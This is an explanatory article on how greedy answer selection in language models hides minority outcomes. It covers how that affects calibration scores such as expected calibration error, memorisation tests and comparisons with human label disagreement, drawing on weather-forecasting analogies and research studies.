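# How greedy answer selection hides minority outcomes when judging AI calibration

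## What do a model's answers and its probabilities each tell us?

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. A second procedure, the answer rule, uses those probabilities to choose one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The answer a user reads therefore depends on both the model's probabilities and the answer rule chosen by whoever configured the system.

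Evaluators often want to know whether a model's probabilities can be trusted, for example whether it rains on about 40% of the days when the model gives rain a 40% chance. The answers alone may not show this. If the model always reports the likelier outcome, it answers "no rain" whether it gives rain a 40% chance or a 4% chance. Rain at 40% is a minority outcome, meaning one with real probability that is not the likeliest, and answers chosen this way do not show it.

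A model's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes, and its output is the answer it gives after the selection rule is applied. "Belief" here refers only to those probabilities and implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

### From next-token probabilities to an answer

The network computes one score per token from the text so far, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is then a product. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text, define a language model this way:

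P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

Each token's probability also depends on the question. Suppose a model forecasts a winter day in two tokens. For the first token, it assigns 60% to "light" and 40% to "no". After "light", it assigns 55% to "rain" and 45% to "snow", and after "no", it assigns 100% to "precipitation". Multiplying the probabilities of the two tokens in each answer gives 33% for light rain, 27% for light snow and 40% for no precipitation.

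Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a model supplies an entire probability distribution rather than a "best" word, and that choosing a word is a separate decision. Aboulalaâ pictures the distribution as a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. Sampling picks a random point on the line and takes the token whose piece contains it, while greedy answer selection always takes the token with the longest piece. If the most probable token has a probability of 45%, greedy selection writes it every time, while sampling writes something else in 55% of draws.

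Greedy selection, which takes the most likely token at each step, does not always produce the most likely answer. In the winter forecast, it takes "light" first, because that token has a probability of 60% and the alternative has 40%, and then "rain". The resulting answer has a probability of 33%, while another had 40%. Welleck and colleagues therefore describe greedy selection as a way to approximate the most likely sequence. Sampling each token from the model's probabilities instead produces each whole answer at a rate equal to the product of its token probabilities, so light snow would appear in 27% of draws. When the answer is a single token from a closed list, such as yes or no, the most likely token is also the most likely option.

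Most systems people use involve some kind of random draw. Before the draw, a temperature setting below 1 sharpens the probabilities and one above 1 flattens them. Greedy selection is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default to 1.0 for programmers calling their models, and several frontier models now reject any other sampling settings. The companies do not disclose what their chat products use.

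### Three ways to read a belief

For a yes-or-no question, an evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1. Free text is harder because different strings can have the same meaning. To get the probability of a dry day, the evaluator has to add up the probabilities of "No", "no rain", "it will stay dry" and so on. There is also a dispute over whether a token's probability is a belief about an event.

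Repeated sampling lets an evaluator estimate a model's probabilities without access to them. The evaluator asks the same question many times, with random sampling turned on, and counts the answers. This takes many calls, and the result is only an estimate. If the model's probability of rain is 40%, the share of "rain" answers in a hundred draws will fall within about five points of 40% roughly two times in three. The method doesn't work under greedy selection, because all hundred answers would be the same.

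The remaining way is to ask the model for a number. This is popular largely because it works with any chat product. But the answer rule selects the tokens in a stated "40%" too, so the number is an output that describes a belief and may describe it wrongly.

These readings can disagree, sometimes by a lot. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used greedy selection to get answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets, asking for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each guess fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts. The guesses' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the context also changed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated.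 Such differences may partly explain why earlier comparisons disagreed about which reading is best.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above their actual accuracy. A model's sampled answers can also differ from the probabilities it states. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's gpt-4o to choose between two options in a 70/30 ratio. It chose the first option in all 200 calls, though it gave the ratio correctly when asked for it as numbers.

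Other evidence suggests that a model's probabilities and decisions can reflect a single degree of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single hidden number per case to represent the model's degree of belief, and tested whether the number inferred from some responses could predict the others. It ranked the unseen responses correctly in about 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones.

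So disagreement is not inevitable, and it seems to shrink as models improve. The largest gaps above come from older or smaller models, although Kim and Kang also found their effect in models of up to 72 billion parameters. All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's responses were written, so their result is better evidence about stated numbers and decisions than about token probabilities. A claim about what a model believes is hard to assess without knowing which measurement it is based on.

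### Calibration, and a thousand questions about rain

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. In the standard illustration, given by the statistician A. P. Dawid, a forecaster is well calibrated if 30% of the events assigned a 30% probability happen in the long run, and likewise at every other level. Weather forecasters call this property reliability. It can only be judged over many forecasts. Rain after a single 30% forecast is no evidence of a fault, since three such days in ten should be wet. Calibration also guarantees little by itself. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* notes that someone who forecast the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated but no help in choosing a day for a picnic.

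An invented example shows the difference between a model's belief and its output. A model is asked 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each about whether it will rain at a particular place on a particular day. Its belief, read from the token probabilities of the two answers, is 40% rain on 500 of the questions and 10% on the other 500. The model is perfectly calibrated, so it rains in 200 cases from the first group and 50 from the second. The model answers greedily, which means it always gives the more probable answer.

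| Model's probability of rain | Questions | Rain occurs | Greedy answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 200 | No rain | 300 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | No rain | 450 |
| Both groups | 1,000 | 250 | No rain | 750 |

Suppose a model answers "no rain" a thousand times and is right 75% of the time. What could an evaluator conclude from the answers and the weather records if she can't see the probabilities?

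She can report the accuracy. If she knows that the rule was greedy, she can also infer that the model put rain at no more than 50% on every question, but she can't infer anything more about its probabilities. A model that gave rain 25% on all 1,000 questions would have produced the same record and would be calibrated, like Dawid's forecaster who always gives the same number. A model that gave rain 1% on every question would also have produced that record, but it would be very badly calibrated, because it rained 25 times as often as its probabilities implied. Any score computed only from answers and outcomes would therefore be the same for all of these models.

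The accuracy figure is also less informative than it looks. *Verification* (2022), the US National Weather Service's instruction on checking forecasts, describes a similar case. If a place has no strong gusts 80% of the time, a forecaster who always predicts no strong gusts will be right 80% of the time without showing any skill.

A model's answer can imply certainty that its probabilities lack. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, calls plain yes-or-no forecasts "completely confident" and points out that "rain today" implies a probability of 1, whereas a 40% forecast of rain also states a 60% chance of none. An evaluator who read the model's answers this way would count 1,000 forecasts of 0% rain, 250 of them wrong, and call the model overconfident. That would be correct for the model that gave rain a 1% chance but not for the calibrated model, because the certainty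 in its answers came from the answer rule rather than its probabilities.

### Why weather forecasters have tools for this

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before language models existed. For decades they have issued both probabilities and yes-or-no forecasts, and checked both against what happened. The Weather Bureau office in Roswell, New Mexico, gave numerical chances of rain as early as 1920, and a nationwide US programme began in 1965. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), a review for statisticians, describes meteorology as the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail.

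Following the meteorologist A. H. Murphy, the National Weather Service uses "consistency" for the match between a forecaster's judgement and the forecast they issue. It treats this separately from "quality", the match between the forecast and the weather. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 40% but announces a dry day has issued an inconsistent forecast, whether or not it rains.

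Weather forecasts provide a real counterpart to the invented thousand questions. From February 1963 to January 1965, the duty forecasters at Philadelphia assigned a probability of rain or snow to each upcoming period, usually twelve hours long. Stallard tabulated the results in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*. Among the forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead, 49 gave a probability of 40%, and rain or snow followed 18 of them, or 37%. Rain or snow followed the 10% forecasts about 10% of the time.

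Stallard complained that forecasters too often made a flat forecast of rain or no rain "to avoid criticism", when they couldn't do so accurately. His table for Philadelphia covers 1,462 forecasts at this range and 262 wet periods. In 113 of those wet periods, the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 40% or lower. If the office had announced only the likelier outcome, all 113 would have been recorded as forecasts of no rain.

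## How does picking the likeliest answer remove minority outcomes?

A forecast office that announces only the likelier of two outcomes never announces one with a probability below 50%, so its forecasts would have omitted the 113 wet periods at Philadelphia. A language model that answers greedily from a closed list omits outcomes in the same way. Greedy selection loses more outcomes in longer answers, because choosing the likeliest token at each step may not produce the likeliest answer, and the likeliest wording may express the less likely meaning.

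### Closed lists

Suppose a model predicts the weather on 1,000 different days by choosing "dry", "rain" or "snow" for each. For every day, it gives dry weather a probability of 45%, rain 35% and snow 20%. If those probabilities are calibrated, it rains on about 350 of the days and snows on about 200. Greedy selection always picks the likeliest answer, so it answers "dry" all 1,000 times and never "rain" or "snow", even though the model gives those two a combined probability of 55%.

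Added up over all the questions, the model's probabilities for rain imply 0.35 × 1,000 = 350 rainy days. But the selected answer is "rain" only when rain has the largest probability, which never happens here. With 10,000 such questions, the probabilities would imply 3,500 rainy days, and there would still be no "rain" answers.

The more options a question has, the more probability greedy selection can leave out. With two options, the less likely one can have at most 50%. With ten, a model could give one option 11% and the other nine just under 10% each. Greedy selection would output the 11% option every time and leave out the other 89%.

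Picking the likeliest answer overcounts that outcome by as much as it undercounts the others. A model that gave rain a 60% chance on each of 1,000 questions would answer "rain" 1,000 times, though its probabilities imply only 600 rainy days. The answers also don't change in proportion to the probabilities. If an update raises the model's probability of rain from 5% to 49% on a set of yes-or-no questions, every answer stays "no", but a further rise to 51% changes them all to "yes". An evaluator who compared only the answers would miss the first change and overstate the second, much smaller one.

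### Answers several tokens long

In the winter forecast, greedy selection wrote "light rain" although "no precipitation" was more probable. The effect doesn't depend on one token being certain, as "precipitation" was there. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4. The best continuation after A has a probability of 0.5, and the best after B has 0.9:

A, then its best continuation: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

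B, then its best continuation: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Greedy selection chooses A without measuring what follows it. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, emphasises that the procedure never changes a token it has already written, so it never finds the better path through B.

Better training would not remove the problem. In *Reflection-Window Decoding*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that even if a model's token probabilities are exactly right, its greedy answer can still differ from its most probable answer of the same length. Under some simplifying assumptions, they also showed that when the greedy text becomes less probable than the better text, the greedy text's best next token must have a probability below the probability of the better text up to and including that point, divided by the probability of the greedy text before it. In the example, this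 ratio is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6, and the best continuation after A has a lower probability, 0.5. A run of uncertain tokens is therefore a reason to suspect an earlier choice, but not proof, since uncertainty also arises when there are many good ways to continue.

How often this matters in practice seems to depend on the task. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports testing for the gap on a tightly constrained puzzle and not finding it. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave its own answer a far higher probability than the alternative solution supplied for comparison. The paper presents this as narrow evidence about well-defined problems and says creative writing might differ.

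In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, for example, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and compared its greedy continuation with the passage's next 50 tokens. The two matched for 36 tokens. The model ranked the real 37th token second, so greedy selection picked a different one, and the text never returned to the original. Given the real 37th token, the model would have ranked every remaining token of the passage first. The real continuation was more probable as a whole than the greedy one, and sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step would have produced it 16.2% of the time.

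Greedy selection is still common. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, notes that Google's Gemini report uses it and that standard programming interfaces offer it.

A more thorough search would not restore the minority outcomes either. At best it would find the mode, which is the most probable outcome of a distribution, and the mode for a long text can hold very little of the total probability. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a text in which the likeliest word has a probability of 0.45 at each of seven steps. The most probable text then has a probability of 0.45⁷, or about 0.0037. (The paper prints 0.0023, which is 0.42⁷.) Even a perfect search would return a text that accounts for less than 0.4% of the total probability.

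### One meaning, several wordings

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's weather in its own words and gives "rain" a probability of 0.20, "wet" 0.20, "showers" 0.15 and "dry" 0.45. Greedy selection picks "dry" because it is the most likely single answer. But the other three answers mean much the same thing, and their combined probability is 0.55. Greedy selection therefore removes the more probable outcome, because that outcome's probability is split across several wordings.

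Holtzman, West and colleagues named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). In one of their examples, the question is which nation in North America is the most populous. OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it favours "Canada" when the other option is "U.S. of A.", because that is a rare way to write the right answer. Whole sentences also compete, such as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", a pair from *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025).

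Holtzman and colleagues tried to correct for rare wordings by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on the easier half of ARC, a set of school science exams, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), explained how to measure the effect and when it can be ignored. The measure is the total probability of all wordings of the listed options, minus the probability of the wordings on the list. This gives the probability on unlisted synonyms. Competition between wordings cannot change the chosen answer if the probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the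 forecaster's list offers only "dry" and "rain". The gap is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, while "wet" and "showers" hold 0.35, so the choice of wording could change the answer. It does in this case, because "rain", "wet" and "showers" total 0.55, more than the 0.45 for "dry".

Real models can split much of their probability among slightly different versions of the same text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Meta's Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, and the greedy continuation, which differed slightly, had 14.8%. All versions within five token edits of the original had a combined probability of at least 71.6%. An evaluator who looked only at the probability of either string would have concluded that the model probably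 wouldn't reproduce the passage, even though it would usually produce a nearly identical version.

### The mode in machine translation

Before chatbots were common, machine translation researchers argued over what can be learned about a model from its mode, the most probable output. Their systems usually looked for the most probable translation by beam search, which works like greedy selection but keeps several partial texts at each step instead of one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search and applied it to an English–German test set. The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search usually missed the mode, even when it kept 100 partial texts. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems needed just the right amount of search error to work, and they attributed this to flaws in the models.

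Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, criticized judging a whole distribution by its mode. They trained systems to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English. For each input sentence, they sampled 1,000 translations from the model's unaltered probabilities. On sentences held back from training, these samples resembled human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search outputs were usually shorter and matched the human translations less well.

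The models also spread their probability thinly across many translations. On the held-back sentences, the different translations among the 1,000 draws together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language direction. On separate test sets, they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for German and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali. In those last two languages, the beam search output, which researchers had been using to judge the models, appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of the test sentences.

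The empty translation was also rare. For most sentences it never appeared in 1,000 draws, and for the rest it appeared 1.2 times on average. An output with a probability of around one in a thousand can be the mode if every other individual output is less likely.

In Eikema and Aziz's tests, single random samples scored up to 14.4 points below beam search on METEOR, a measure of similarity to a human translation. They also tested a rule that draws 30 samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest. Averaged over the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, this rule scored 26.0 against 24.3 for beam search, but for German it scored 34.4 against 37.1. Similar wordings raise one another's scores under this rule, which helps when a meaning is split across several wordings, but the rule still returns only one translation.

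Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) replied in defence of the mode in *MAP's not dead yet*, but agreed that a bad mode need not mean a bad model. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 useless outputs instead. A perfectly trained model still has a good translation as its mode if that fraction is below one third. A scientific paper, by contrast, might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. Each is then so improbable that one bad example in a trillion would make a useless output the mode, even though a random draw would almost never produce it.

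To address this, Yoshida and colleagues exclude the useless outputs and search again. A Chinese–English system's most probable translation was empty for 57.7% of sentences. When they required a particular length, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent, as long as that length was sufficient. For a headline about an attack in Thailand, the most probable translation overall was empty, while the most probable translation of 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." They could run this exact search only for outputs of up to 12 tokens.

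Empty modes also occurred in a general language model. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained to follow instructions. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. This fits the negative result on the constrained puzzle, since the mode is most informative when few answers are acceptable.

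The reply is a good argument for using the mode to produce text, but a weaker one for treating the mode as evidence of what a model believes. The translation about the Thai bombing was accurate, but its reported probability was about 0.007%. Someone who saw only that sentence would learn almost nothing about the rest of the distribution.

### Tests for memorised text

The same loss affects developers' published measurements of how much training text their models can reproduce. This copying matters when the text is private or under copyright. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), the standard test in research and in reports on new models gives a model the start of a training passage and records only whether its greedy continuation matches the rest exactly.

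A passage that fails the greedy test can be more likely to appear under sampling than one that passes. Take a 50-token continuation in which every token has a probability of 90%. It passes because each token is the most likely choice, but sampling would produce the whole continuation only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the time. The Pythia passage with the second-choice token fails, although sampling would produce it 16.2% of the time, about 30 times as often.

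An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can avoid this by multiplying them to get the probability of the real continuation. This takes one pass through the model and no repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 passages from Enron's emails. Cooper and colleagues did the same on 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia, in the study with the *Gatsby* passage.

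| Study | Model and type of match | Greedy test | Test based on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, exact | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Hayes and colleagues | Pythia 12B, exact | 3.07% | 16.07% |
| Cooper and colleagues | OLMo 2 32B, exact | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Cooper and colleagues | OLMo 2 32B, within five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The gaps are larger for Pythia partly because Hayes and colleagues' figures are maximums, which include every passage that sampling would eventually produce given unlimited attempts. The OLMo figures count only continuations with a probability of at least 0.1%.

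The greedy test can overstate the risk of memorised text appearing when someone makes only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with at least an even chance of appearing approached the greedy rate of 1.3% only after more than 17 attempts per passage. The greedy test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B showed more memorised text than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B on the greedy test, but when Hayes and colleagues compared the models by probability, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts.

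A high probability does not prove memorisation by itself, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with similar passages from after its training ended. With continuations of only 10 tokens, greedy selection reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which the model could not have memorised. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A greedy score is always 0 or 1, so an evaluator can't raise the threshold to exclude predictable text. If she uses probabilities instead, she can set the threshold just above the level that unseen text reaches.

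For long passages, the probability that indicates memorisation can be extremely low. Using newer books by the same authors as a baseline, the team found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. For more than half of the book, the evidence of memorisation is probabilities too small for 100,000 random draws to reproduce the text reliably.

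## What does the usual calibration score leave out?

A greedy memorisation test uses none of a model's probabilities. The most common calibration score, expected calibration error (ECE), uses only the probability of the answer the model chose for each question. Researchers proposed ECE in 2015 for yes-or-no classification, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) established the standard version for questions with many options.

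### How the score works

For each question, the evaluator takes the likeliest option in the closed list and notes its probability, called the confidence. She sorts the questions into groups with similar confidence, usually ten or fifteen equal ranges between 0 and 1. In each group she compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The score is the average gap, weighted by group size:

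ECE = sum over groups of (questions in the group ÷ all questions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. It answers another 40 with an average confidence of 0.60 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. For free text, evaluators often use a confidence given in the model's output, in words or numbers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that even defining "the prediction" and its confidence is then hard.

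The formula has no term for the options the model didn't choose. This can hide errors even when there are only two options and a 60% chance of no rain fixes the chance of rain at 40%, because ECE groups "rain" and "no rain" answers that have the same confidence. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance on 100 days and a 30% chance on another 100, and it rains on 80 of the first and 40 of the second. The model is right 80 times when it answers "rain" and 60 times when it answers "no rain", so it is right on 140 of 200 days, or 70%, which matches its confidence. ECE is zero, although the model's chance of rain was ten points too low in both groups of days. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) therefore aren't quite right when they say in their survey, *Classifier Calibration*, that ECE's standard of calibration is equivalent to the stricter ones when there are two outcomes.

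### Three outcomes and a perfect score

With three outcomes the errors can be much larger. Suppose a model's token probabilities for "dry", "rain" and "snow" are the same on each of 1,000 winter days:

| Outcome | Model's probability | Actual frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Snow | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The model answers "dry" with 60% confidence on each of 1,000 days and is right on 600 of them, so its ECE is zero. But it gave snow only a 5% chance each day, or about 50 days in total, and it snowed on 350. A road crew that went out whenever the chance of snow was at least 20% would never have gone out. A second model that kept dry at 60% but gave rain 5% and snow 35% would have matched how often all three outcomes occurred, and its ECE would also have been zero.

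*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) gives an example in which even the chosen answers have the wrong probabilities. A model makes two forecasts equally often. The first gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but they occur with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The second gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0, but the frequencies are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The top answer has a confidence of 0.6 in both forecasts. It is right 70% of the time in the first and 50% in the second, which averages to 60%, so ECE is again zero even though all six probabilities are wrong.

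### Top-answer, per-outcome and full-distribution calibration

ECE estimates top-answer calibration, which requires only that answers given with, say, 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Per-outcome calibration applies the same test to each outcome separately. For example, it should have snowed on 5% of the days when the model gave snow a 5% chance, whatever answer it chose. The winter model fails this test for both rain and snow.

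Full-distribution calibration is stricter still. Across all the days on which the model gave dry weather 60%, rain 35% and snow 5%, the weather has to divide in exactly those proportions. Silva Filho and colleagues call the three standards confidence, classwise and multiclass calibration, and they warn that later authors don't always appreciate how weak confidence calibration is.

A model can pass the per-outcome test and still fail the full one. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a case with 40 questions and three outcomes, A, B and C:

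| Probabilities of A, B, C | Questions | Times A, B, C occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 10 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 10 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 10 | 2, 7, 1 |

The model gave A a probability of 0.4 on 20 questions, and A occurred on 8 of them. It gave A 0.3 on the other 20, and A occurred on 6. The forecasts for B and C are also calibrated, but no row's outcome frequencies match its full forecast. The model also fails the top-answer test, because its answer in the first two rows had 40% confidence but was right on 7 of 20 questions, or 35%. This is a rare exception to the order from weakest to strongest, since per-outcome calibration does not always ensure top-answer calibration. Full-distribution calibration guarantees both.

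The stricter tests need more data. To measure top-answer calibration, an evaluator needs one confidence per question and a record of which answers were right. Per-outcome calibration requires the model's probability for every listed outcome, a record of which one occurred, and enough questions for the rare outcomes to turn up. An outcome with a 5% chance will occur only about 50 times in 1,000 questions.

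Checking full-distribution calibration requires many questions on which the model gave nearly the same set of probabilities. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) estimated models' probabilities from 20 sampled answers per question and sorted the results into 4^(C−1) groups, where C is the number of options. That makes 16 groups for three options and would make 262,144 for ten. They also corrected the models' probabilities and found that expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly uncorrelated with how much the answers improved.

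An easier step is to apply the ECE formula to more than the top answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) studies models that give several answers, each with a confidence, and reports ECE for the first answer alone and for all the answers pooled. Pooling the three probabilities in the winter example would raise ECE from zero to 0.20.

### Flat confidence

A low ECE doesn't show that a model can tell easy questions from hard ones. The model that gave rain a 25% chance on all 1,000 questions has an ECE of zero because its confidence in "no rain" was always 75%, which matched its accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states the general rule that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives zero ECE, even though right and wrong answers get the same confidence score. The Brier score, a squared-error measure, does not reward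 constant confidence in this way.

Something similar happened in a small 2026 benchmark on bird taxonomy. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated the sizes of bird genera, families and orders, with 54 questions for each model. By ECE alone, OpenAI's gpt-4o was the best calibrated. Its confidence hardly varied and happened to be close to its accuracy, which also hardly varied. Two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, made the smallest errors. The ranking is unreliable because each of the ten confidence groups holds only about five questions on average. But a larger sample would not remove the flaw in ECE, because a forecast with constant confidence can match average accuracy at any sample size.

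*When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (2026) tested three models on predicting the next event in computer programs that do several things at once. None had a lower ECE than a base-rate forecast that never changed. The models were also badly overconfident, with average confidence of 50% to 58% and accuracy of 32% to 36%. An evaluator who saw only the best model's ECE of 0.140 would not know that a forecast with no information about the individual program had done at least as well.

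### When people disagree about the answer

Unlike a rain forecast, many language judgments, such as whether a comment is hateful or whether one sentence implies another, can't be checked against an observed outcome. Researchers usually ask several people and treat the most common label as correct, which amounts to greedy selection applied to people's answers.

The usual calibration score can't test a model's probability for the minority label because it counts only the majority label as correct. If people split 60/40 on each of 1,000 questions, the minority label is never the recorded answer. A model that gives it 40% will look far too unsure of the majority label, and it could get a perfect score only by giving the minority label zero.

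*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the distortion can be. It uses ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences, deciding whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence is that an elderly woman is crafting a design on a loom, and the second is that the woman is sewing. The votes were 35 for "follows", 34 for "contradicts" and 31 for "neither".

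Baan and colleagues scored a hypothetical classifier that copies these vote shares exactly. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is 100% accurate, but its average confidence is only about 75%, which gives it an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they had trained for the task, scored 0.14, so by this measure it was better calibrated than a perfect copy of human judgement. The sentence pairs in ChaosNLI were chosen because an earlier panel of five had split on them, so the distortion would be smaller on a more typical dataset.

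The alternative is to compare the model's probabilities with the full spread of human labels. Baan and colleagues did this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the winter example it is 0.30. The researchers then flattened RoBERTa's probabilities, using the temperature that gave the lowest ECE. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer badly wrong forecasts but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

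Adjusting a model to fit majority labels can make its probabilities worse. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with one ambiguous group of examples whose true labels split 70/30. When they chose a temperature to fit the majority labels, ECE against those labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against labels drawn at the true rates rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

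On ChaosNLI the same adjustment helped because the model was so overconfident. For a larger version of RoBERTa, the error against randomly drawn human labels fell from 27.79% to 10.55%. When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to one randomly chosen person's label per question, the error fell to 2.82%. Over many questions, a view held by 30% of people appears in about 30% of these labels. One label per question can't show how people split on that question, but it was enough to set a single temperature for the whole dataset, and it costs less to collect than a majority vote.

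*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people judge cyberbullying to be, found a similar division. Adjusting the temperature without information about the spread of labels closed about half the gap to the human distribution. A small correction fitted to that spread closed most of the rest.

### What models capture of human disagreement

Models' probabilities contain some information about minority views. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models to state a probability for each category. They then compared human votes with each response's full probabilities and with its most likely category alone. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For 3,575 news sentences, each judged by five people as factual, opinion or mixed, Claude Sonnet 5's full probabilities had an average divergence of 0.130,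 compared with 0.259 for its most likely category alone. On a set of hate speech judgements, the figures were 0.178 and 0.232. The full probabilities were closer to the votes for all three models on both datasets.

Being closer than a single label is a weak test, though. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models' repeated answers reproduce human disagreement about emotions. They used 2,000 Reddit comments, each of which three to five people had labelled with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Four models labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. For comparison, the team included a version of RoBERTa trained on the same collection of comments.

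| Model | Divergence from human labels | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

Divergence here runs from 0 to 1. The correlation measures whether a model's labels are more spread out on comments that people disagree about more. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) argues for using both kinds of measure, since a model can be less certain on the right questions and still understate the disagreement. Conversely, Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four untrained models, but its correlation was hardly better than the others'. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its low divergence to caution, since it chose "neutral" more often than people did and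 so avoided large errors.

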